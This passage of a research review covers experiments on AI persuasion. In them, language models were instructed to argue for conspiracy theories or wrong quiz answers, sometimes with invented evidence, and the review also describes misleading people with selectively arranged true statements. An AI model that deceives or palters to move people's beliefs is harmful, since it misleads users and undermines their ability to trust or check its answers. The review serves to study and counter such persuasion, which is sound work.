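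If the pattern is real, a chatbot that doubts surprising news could mislead people more than one that is too quick to believe it. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when it denied that Maduro had been captured, and in all four of its wrong verdicts in the 2023 experiment.

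## Whether an AI persuades better when it argues for the truth

Researchers can test whether truth makes an argument more persuasive by choosing at random which side the AI argues, instead of relying on the mistakes it makes on its own. If true positions are easier to defend, or if people notice flaws in the case for a false one, the AI should persuade them more when it argues for the truth.

For the 2026 chemtrails paper, Costello and colleagues ran four studies in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. They call arguing for a theory "bunking" and arguing against it "debunking".

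### Arguing for and against the same theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and explained why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. They rated their confidence in a one-sentence version of it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A random half then talked to an AI told to argue for the theory, and the other half to an AI told to argue against it. The instructions were otherwise the same. The researchers told the AI to make the most compelling case it could and argue like a confident expert, and they allowed it to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might not be accurate.

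Bunking nearly always meant arguing for something false. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The truth advantage was −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 1.0, so any advantage for the truth was probably no more than about a point. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, which was just as willing to promote conspiracy theories. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, and the difference was again not significant.

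Neither study had a control group, because people who chatted about something else in earlier experiments had hardly changed their minds. The lack of a control group probably matters little. If belief tended to fall by one point regardless of what the AI said, debunking would look one point stronger than it was and bunking one point weaker.

Very large changes were more common with debunking. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues think bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon their theory more fully. But the scale may explain part of the difference. Average belief started at 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35.

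People also liked the misleading AI better. In Study 1 they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it told them more that they had not heard before. They found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. One likely reason is that the debunking AI had to challenge a theory that participants found partly credible, while the bunking AI agreed with it. (A later analysis that pools all four studies has the ratings the other way round. This contradicts the results of Studies 1 and 2 and the paper's own summary, so it is probably a slip.)

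These results suggest that invented facts persuaded people about as well as real ones. That fits the idea that people respond to evidence but can't easily check it during a conversation.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking lost almost two-thirds of its effect.

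| | Change in belief: bunking | Change in belief: debunking | False claims: bunking | False claims: debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truth advantage in Study 3 was about 6.4 points, partly because the AI did not always do as instructed. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

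0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Of the about 7 points that bunking lost between Studies 2 and 3, about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the AI failed to argue its side. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the AI argued for the theory, or would have done so if asked, debunking still had a 3.1-point advantage, but it was barely statistically significant.

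Costello and colleagues did not preregister Study 3, meaning they did not publicly file a separate plan for it beforehand. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average than those in Study 2, which makes comparisons between the two studies less certain. The comparison between bunking and debunking within Study 3 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups.

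The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth in Study 3 probably came from limits on what it could say, since nothing had made the participants better at spotting falsehoods. Such limits protect people only if the AI can distinguish true claims from false ones. Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to deceive anyone when it denied the capture of Maduro, and an instruction to be accurate might not have helped unless it also led ChatGPT to search the web.

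### Misleading people with true statements

Even an AI told to be accurate raised belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do so by paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. A fact-checker checking each statement might find nothing to correct. For example, an AI arguing for chemtrails could truthfully say that governments have paid for aircraft to release chemicals into clouds to make it rain, but leave out that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners.

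People also palter, which means using true statements to create false impressions. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts when they have a goal, cites 2017 research on this by Rogers and colleagues. It also cites evidence that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them, so a text could mislead without leaving anything out.

To see whether bunking depended on lies, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. Bunking still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, so frequent lies don't seem to be necessary. However, some of these conversations may have been accurate because the theory had more real evidence behind it, which would also make it easier to argue for. In Study 3, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation,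 so an error rate of 5.9% still comes to roughly seven false claims for every ten conversations, and one convincing false claim might be enough to persuade someone.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also suggests that lying adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. When researchers told a model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because its rate of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may matter most when an AI can't lie, since *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that persuaders rarely did it without also making false statements.

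### Newer models

In Study 4, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their usual safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models usually followed the instructions.

| Model | Tried to bunk when instructed | False claims when bunking | Change in belief: bunking | Change in belief: debunking |
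|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Across the three models, bunking and debunking had almost identical average effects, at 20.1 and 20.3 points, though Claude was more effective at bunking and Gemini at debunking. Both averages are larger than GPT-4o's effects in the earlier studies, perhaps because the newer models wrote about twice as much. Claude raised belief the most even though it made the fewest false claims of the three, which is another hint that telling more lies doesn't make an AI more persuasive.

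The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, complied with the bunking instructions in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 63% and declined in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points in this bunking group, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A company can evidently build a powerful model that seldom argues for conspiracy theories, but the other three models show that ordinary safeguards don't guarantee this. GPT-5.2's result reveals little about how well people resist false arguments, because the model so rarely made them.

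Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no reliable difference. The gap between the effects of bunking and debunking also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an "inside job" and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, the American military base that features in stories about aliens.

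### Reversing the false belief

After every bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. They then gave GPT-4o the transcript and instructed it to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 2, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. In Study 4, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted.

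So the corrections more than undid the effect of bunking when compared with people's initial beliefs, but they look less successful when compared with debunking alone. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below where they had started, about 6 points lower than people who heard a misleading case and then its correction. In Study 2 the difference was nearly 10 points. This could be a continued influence effect, but the conversations also had different aims. The debunking AI argued against the whole theory, while the correcting AI focused on the false claims in the transcript.

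Conditions for the correction were unusually good, because it came within minutes, addressed the claims people had just heard, and came after they were told that the AI had probably misled them. People who are misled by a chatbot at home usually aren't told.

### What people would post

Before and after the conversation in Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. They did not publish the posts because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

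Debunking lowered the share of people who would post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Bunking raised the share who would post in favour by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Even among conversations where the AI argued its assigned side, debunking changed people's posts about three times as much as bunking did.

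Debunking also affected posts more than bunking did among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This caution helps the truth when others already consider the false claim disreputable, as they often do with conspiracy theories, but it might do nothing to stop a respectable falsehood from spreading.

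### Truth or direction

In these studies, the AI that argued for the truth was also nearly always the AI that tried to lower belief. Doubt might be easier or harder to create than belief, whether or not the claim is true. Let *t* be the truth advantage and *d* the extra effect of arguing against a claim instead of for it. Then

debunking effect − bunking effect = *t* + *d*

In Study 1 this difference was −1.5 points. If people are 4 points easier to move towards doubt than towards belief, the truth advantage was −5.5 points, meaning falsehoods were more persuasive. If they are 4 points easier to move towards belief, the truth advantage was 2.5 points. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the experiment with true theories. Debunking would then mean arguing for a falsehood, so the difference would be *d* − *t*. Subtracting this from the result for false theories and halving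 the answer would give *t*.

Some evidence suggests that AI can create doubt more easily than confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which was told to strengthen their views, weaken them, or talk about something non-political. The AI made people less confident in their views but showed no sign of making them more confident. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, which seems to describe the same project, report that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points.

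Truth is unlikely to explain this asymmetry, because opinions about housing policy are not true or false in the way that claims about chemtrails are. People who already felt sure of their views may have had little room to become more confident. Costello's participants had more room because they started near the middle of the scale. But in the experiments with news headlines and other claims, wrong corrections also changed belief ratings at least twice as much as wrong confirmations did. If the same is true of conspiracy theories, the nearly equal effects in Studies 1 and 2 could mask a disadvantage for the truth.

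However, people found the bunking AI more collaborative and its information fresher, perhaps more because it was promoting an intriguing theory than because the theory was false. If so, *d* could be negative, and the truth might have a small advantage.

Bunking, or arguing for a false claim, differs slightly from wrongly correcting a true one. The two overlap, because an AI that persuades someone that the September 11 attacks were an inside job also persuades them to reject the true account. But Costello's participants already half believed their theories. Someone who has just read a reliable report of an event has better reason to resist a chatbot's claim that the event never happened.

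The truth advantage may depend heavily on how sure people are to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* estimates it at about 1 point for people with 50% confidence in their initial answer and about 17 points for those with 90%. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, which made the two sides easier to compare, but these may also be the people least able to tell a true case from a false one.

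### A quiz with right and wrong answers

A quiz can show whether truth makes an argument more persuasive, because the persuader always argues for an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions about trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

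For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Correct answers when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
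|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap doesn't show that Claude was more persuasive when it was right, because most people would have chosen the right answer without help. Those who worked alone got 70.2% right.

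As in Han's experiment, good advice was more persuasive than bad advice after accounting for how many answers each could have changed. Claude's good advice fixed about 41% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made, while its bad advice made about 22% of their correct answers wrong.

Comparing odds is another way to allow for what people already knew. People who worked alone gave about 2.36 right answers for every wrong one (70.2/29.8). This rose to 4.68 when Claude argued for right answers and fell to 1.23 when it argued for wrong ones, so Claude multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 or divided them by about 1.9. Its arguments seem to have been nearly as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right, and people's existing knowledge could explain why they followed the right ones more often. The human persuaders had a smaller but similarly balanced effect, multiplying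 the odds by 1.5 and dividing them by 1.4.

This conclusion is less secure because two of the paper's figures appear to conflict. There were only two possible answers, so following Claude when it argued for the truth should be the same as answering correctly. Yet the paper gives 88.6% for following Claude and 82.4% for answering correctly. If 88.6% is the more accurate figure, Claude's truthful advice more than tripled the odds of a correct answer, and arguing for the truth did give it an advantage.

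Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when the AI argued for right answers and 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. Arguments for wrong answers changed the odds of a correct answer somewhat more than arguments for right ones did.

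Claude's style may have contributed to its success. Its chats averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and it used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely". An exploratory analysis linked these words to greater persuasion, and an AI can use them just as easily when it is wrong.

### Contradicting people's answers

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing corrections. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o then argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and people could question it before answering again. In 223 of these sessions, the AI contradicted the person's first answer.

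People switched to the correct answer 74.7% of the time when GPT-4o was right and gave up a correct answer 50.7% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 24 percentage points. But even when GPT-4o agreed with people, they abandoned 18.9% of their wrong answers and only 10.4% of their right ones, so perhaps 8 or 9 of the 24 points have nothing to do with the AI's arguments.

The use of sources may explain some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference material and had it cite evidence, a restriction similar to the one in Costello's Study 3. A false answer should be harder for an AI to defend when it has to use real evidence than when it can make things up.

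People's accuracy still fell overall, from 62.8% to 58.7%, even though GPT-4o was more persuasive when it was right. Their first answers were correct in 140 of the 223 sessions, so GPT-4o was usually wrong when it contradicted them. It corrected about 62 mistakes but talked people out of about 71 correct answers. The sceptics gave up 39% of their correct answers, compared with 61% for people with mainstream views.

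*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that AI persuades better when it argues for the truth on less familiar topics. People chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for either the true statement or the false one. People's accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. If Claude argued for the true statement about half the time, it must have moved people toward the truth about as often as away from it, although such a small experiment could miss a modest advantage.

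Both teams also had two AIs argue against each other, which improved people's accuracy more than a single AI did. In Rahman's experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, whereas it fell slightly after a conversation with one AI. In Carro's, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. A single AI can leave out whatever weakens its case, but an opponent can point it out, so people may be better at choosing between two arguments than at spotting what is wrong with one. Carro's figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would produce and might have improved on a second attempt anyway.

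## Whether people learn which AI advice to trust

People who can't tell a sound argument from a misleading one might still protect themselves by remembering how often an adviser has been right. Psychologists use the term "calibration" for relying more on advisers that are more reliable. A well-calibrated person would soon stop listening to a chatbot that kept making mistakes, however convincing it sounded.

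Most of the experiments so far gave people little chance to learn which AI advice to trust, because participants talked to an AI only once or didn't find out which of its answers were right until the end. Cameron Jones and colleagues gave people more of a chance in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of four experiments with 1,057 participants.

### Five conversations with an adviser

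Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, if it shrank to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

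They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that it might not always be correct. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

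The table shows the share of participants who switched, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four conversations. Some participants received feedback, meaning they saw the right answer after each conversation.

| Participants advised by an AI | Feedback? | First answer to the fifth question | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
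| 128 students | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 140 adults | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

The groups of 106 and 97 students came from one experiment with 420 students, in which the others received a bare hint instead of a conversation. The 140 adults came from an experiment with 386 people, which also included human advisers.

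The adviser's record made a detectable difference only when people received feedback. Without feedback, even the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. The 420-student experiment is the best evidence for this, because Jones and colleagues randomly chose who received feedback.

The 67% figure also shows a drawback of learning to trust a reliable adviser. In that experiment the AI was always wrong on the fifth question, so two-thirds of these students gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in. They had some reason to do so, because they had just learned from the feedback that the adviser was right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

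### How far four mistakes should lower trust

It is harder to see why 61% of the students in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. One possible reason is that they had found chatbots reliable in the past. Suppose someone simply adds the four mistakes to their earlier experience and estimates

expected accuracy = right answers seen / all answers seen

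If students remember 10 earlier chatbot answers, 8 of them right, seeing four wrong answers lowers their estimate of chatbots' accuracy from 80% to 57% (8/14). If they remember 100 answers, 80 of them right, it falls just to 77% (80/104). The students' average confidence in their own answers was only 21%, on a scale where the researchers took 0% to mean a pure guess. A score of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. A student with long experience of chatbots might therefore still have considered the adviser more reliable than their own judgment.

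An adviser that is normally right 80% of the time should make four mistakes in a row only about once in 600 attempts. Four straight mistakes are therefore a good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the adviser, or that it is less accurate on this kind of question.

The students rated the always-wrong adviser less reliable than the always-right one (2.5 versus 4.1 out of 7), but still mostly followed its advice. They also could not tell whether it was mistaken or dishonest, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told it to mislead them.

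Students without feedback could also partly tell the advisers apart. In the first four conversations of the 128-student experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right one persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. They later rated the always-wrong one as mistaken somewhat more often. Yet on the fifth question they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

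Trust was high from the start. Among the adults, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After it had given four right answers, the share rose to 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 83% comes mostly from conversations in which the AI was right, so the researchers also made a fairer comparison, in which the share rose from 74% to 90%. That rise was only just significant, and they had not planned the test in advance.

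These were short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned no extra money for being right. People who use a chatbot for months see far more of its answers, but they rarely get such prompt and definite feedback. Someone who asks about a diet may wait months for a result and then not know whether the diet caused it.

### Where truth gave the AI an advantage

The truth advantage in these experiments grew with people's confidence, and nearly all of that growth came from people whose first answer was right. In the researchers' model, an AI arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 82% of these people if they were 50% confident, but 60% if they were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, confidence made much less difference (83% and 77%).

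Confident people who were right did not resist wrong hints, which gave an answer without any reasons, as they should have if they just knew more about the subject. In the first four conversations of the 420-student experiment, among students without feedback who disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Right hints persuaded 25% and wrong hints 32%. So something in the conversation seems to have helped people tell good answers from bad ones, as the evidence view predicts.

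This comparison was not planned either, and the gap was small in the first conversation (65% and 59%). Part of the advantage may also have come from the AI's concessions. GPT-4.5 and its successor abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when that answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. One false claim was that a sourdough starter that doubles every day would reach half its tenth-day size on the fifth day. The right answer is the ninth day, and the AI conceded the point in 54% of these conversations. Across the four experiments, the AI persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it did not. Without the conversations in which it conceded, this difference was no longer quite significant.

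Confidence also rarely protects people. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where these experiments found that correct advice was hardly more persuasive than wrong advice.

### AI and human advisers

The experiment with 386 adults switched the AI to GPT-5 and had some participants advise others in its place. Across all five conversations, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for human advisers.

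Past accuracy affected whether people followed an AI much more than whether they followed a human adviser. On the fifth question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

Jones and colleagues describe the result as greater trust in AI, but the quality of the advice could also explain it. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Participants who talked to a human were split almost evenly over which it was, and their guess made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. The human advisers wrote messages a quarter as long as the AI's and often knew little about the subject. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with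 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People can reasonably trust a right answer less when the explanation for it makes no sense.

Human advisers were also worse than the AI at defending falsehoods. They persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. People may give themselves away when they argue for something they don't believe, and an AI may be less likely to do so. However, the drop in persuasion between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between humans and the AI.

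### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people rarely get feedback, a company could instead publish how often its AI is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this kind of information with 377 Americans. DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here means the hidden workings of the AI. Participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. The researchers told half of the participants how accurate it was and that it did better than most humans.

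This information had almost no effect on how people used the advice. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the others 67%. Participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases and their revised estimates in 66%, with no sign of improvement across the 160 photographs. Nine in ten participants would have been right more often if they had copied the AI every time.

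So these participants relied on the AI too little. They also changed their estimates at the wrong times, at least by Bayes' rule. The AI labeled 83% of the people who were over 21, and 30% of those who were not, as "over 21". Those rates can be used to calculate roughly how far each estimate should have changed.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Average change | Change by Bayes' rule |
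|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | +8 points | +24 points |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | −8 points | −32 points |
| About 98% | Under 21 | −20 points | −7 points |

The large changes at the extremes may be sensible if people realised they had been overconfident. The small changes in the middle are harder to defend, because advice is most useful to someone who has little idea of the answer. These averages include people who never learned how accurate the AI was, but they behaved much like those who did.

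The advice came without reasons, which may be why people used it so little. The hints in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also came without reasons. Even when people got no feedback, an AI that could argue for its advice persuaded more than twice as many of them as a hint did. How an AI presents its advice may therefore matter more to people than how often it is right.

### Tone, flattery and political bias

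People found false health information more credible when it came from a more conversational chatbot, in an experiment described in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A company can change its chatbot's tone without changing the facts it gives, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Since all the answers were false, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational style would make true answers more credible by as much.

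Flattery may work in a similar way. In transcripts from experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI's odds of persuading participants were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered them. The researchers accounted for what participants had written first, but they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

Other cues make people too suspicious. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about a belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to be persuasive but truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other political party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief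 executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop. The strongest warning also reduced the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. People who saw it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

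ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the warning reduced its influence without giving people any information about whether its arguments were right. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test wrong corrections, but a general distrust of the chatbot would probably weaken those too. If it reduced both *A* and *W* by 28%, the average gain in the earlier example, where 90% of corrections were right, would fall from 9.6 points to 6.9. A warning like this would help only if most of the chatbot's corrections were wrong.

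An AI's statements about its certainty can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and colleagues gave 208 people an AI's predictions about eight claims, with a certainty score for each prediction. The researchers chose the claims so that the scores were unrelated to whether the predictions were right. People still used 63% of the predictions with high scores and 47% of those with low ones. Some participants also took statistics in the evidence as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed all the sources' names.

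### Explanations and source passages

Many chatbots now link to their sources or explain their answers so that users can check them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted details from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had another AI's explanation of the answer.

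People with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, far more than the 70% that were right. People with the paragraphs accepted 64.7% and people with the article 71.5%. The three groups judged a similar share of answers correctly overall (81%, 83% and 86%), but this hides a large difference. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

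overall accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

Solving for *a* and *b* gives approximate figures for each group.

| Help available | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

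The explanations led people to accept more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy barely fell because most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong, people who saw explanations would have judged about 69% of them correctly, compared with 82% in the other two groups.

This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that it would check the answers. People who saw the explanations also could not open the article. An AI that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less harm.

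In *Show me the evidence*, explanations did no detectable harm when people could also read the evidence. Participants could use the AI's prediction or say the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the incorrect ones, and these shares were similar whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or just restated its prediction. So explanations may do the most harm when people see them instead of the evidence.

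Warren and colleagues made the evidence easy to reach by putting it on the same page as the prediction. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in an earlier study they cite, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. But everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so it can't show how much the evidence helped. People still accepted the wrong predictions more than a third of the time, though the experiment included only four wrong predictions.

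### Buttons for checking an answer

Liao and Sundar tried a simpler remedy in their health experiment. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported it, some had to click the button before continuing, and some had no way of checking. According to McVerry, only people who clicked the button trusted the AI less.

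When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked the button. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, though this can't be true of the group that had to click. A more important limitation is that the chatbot never gave a right answer. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful, so the experiment would need to include right answers to show that checking helps people tell them from wrong ones. The button's usefulness also depends on how accurate the check is, and a company might well use another AI to do the checking.

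### Hearing both sides

Two AIs that argue for opposite answers could help people who have no feedback or record to go on. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, such debates made people more accurate, while a single AI did not. The debates were especially good at keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people with mainstream views, 9% of debates ended with someone switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 23% of conversations with a single AI.

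People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to one AI. For sceptics, the difference was 5 points and not significant. The experiment had few participants, though together they completed 896 sessions. Each session took about 11 minutes, longer than most people would spend checking a claim.

The single AI in this experiment was right only about half the time, by design, which makes debate look better than it would against an ordinary chatbot. People ended up with the correct answer in 84% of the sessions in which the single AI argued for it and in 37% of the others. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, their expected accuracy is therefore

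0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

The formula gives the 70% that people reached after a debate when *q* is about 0.7. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it gives 79%, so hearing both sides would make people less accurate. Debate seems most useful on subjects where a single AI is often wrong, or where someone may have a reason to make it mislead people.

### A chatbot that corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared corrections from a chatbot that had misled people with corrections from other sources. In their study, 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

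All three corrections worked about equally well, lowering belief by 2.8, 2.6 and 3.0 points respectively on a seven-point scale. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the web page or Dr. Kerry corrected it. Many saw the admission as a sign of honesty. One participant said that someone willing to correct their mistakes "will always earn more of my respect".

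Sen and Lee conclude that chatbots should correct their own mistakes to protect their credibility, but it isn't clear that this would improve calibration. Drew made the same mistake in every group, and people who trusted it less afterwards may have been right to do so. The extra trust people had in Drew when it corrected itself would be justified if chatbots that correct themselves are more reliable in future, but the experiment covered one mistake in one session and could not test this. The researchers also measured trust only at the end, so Drew may have lost some trust even when it corrected itself. Their statistical tests seem to cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

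Self-correction also depends on the chatbot detecting its mistake while the user is still there. Sen and Lee planned both Drew's false claim and its correction, but a user who believed ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture would have had little reason to ask again and give the chatbot a chance to correct itself.

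## How often chatbots are wrong, and whether persuasive ones are wrong more often

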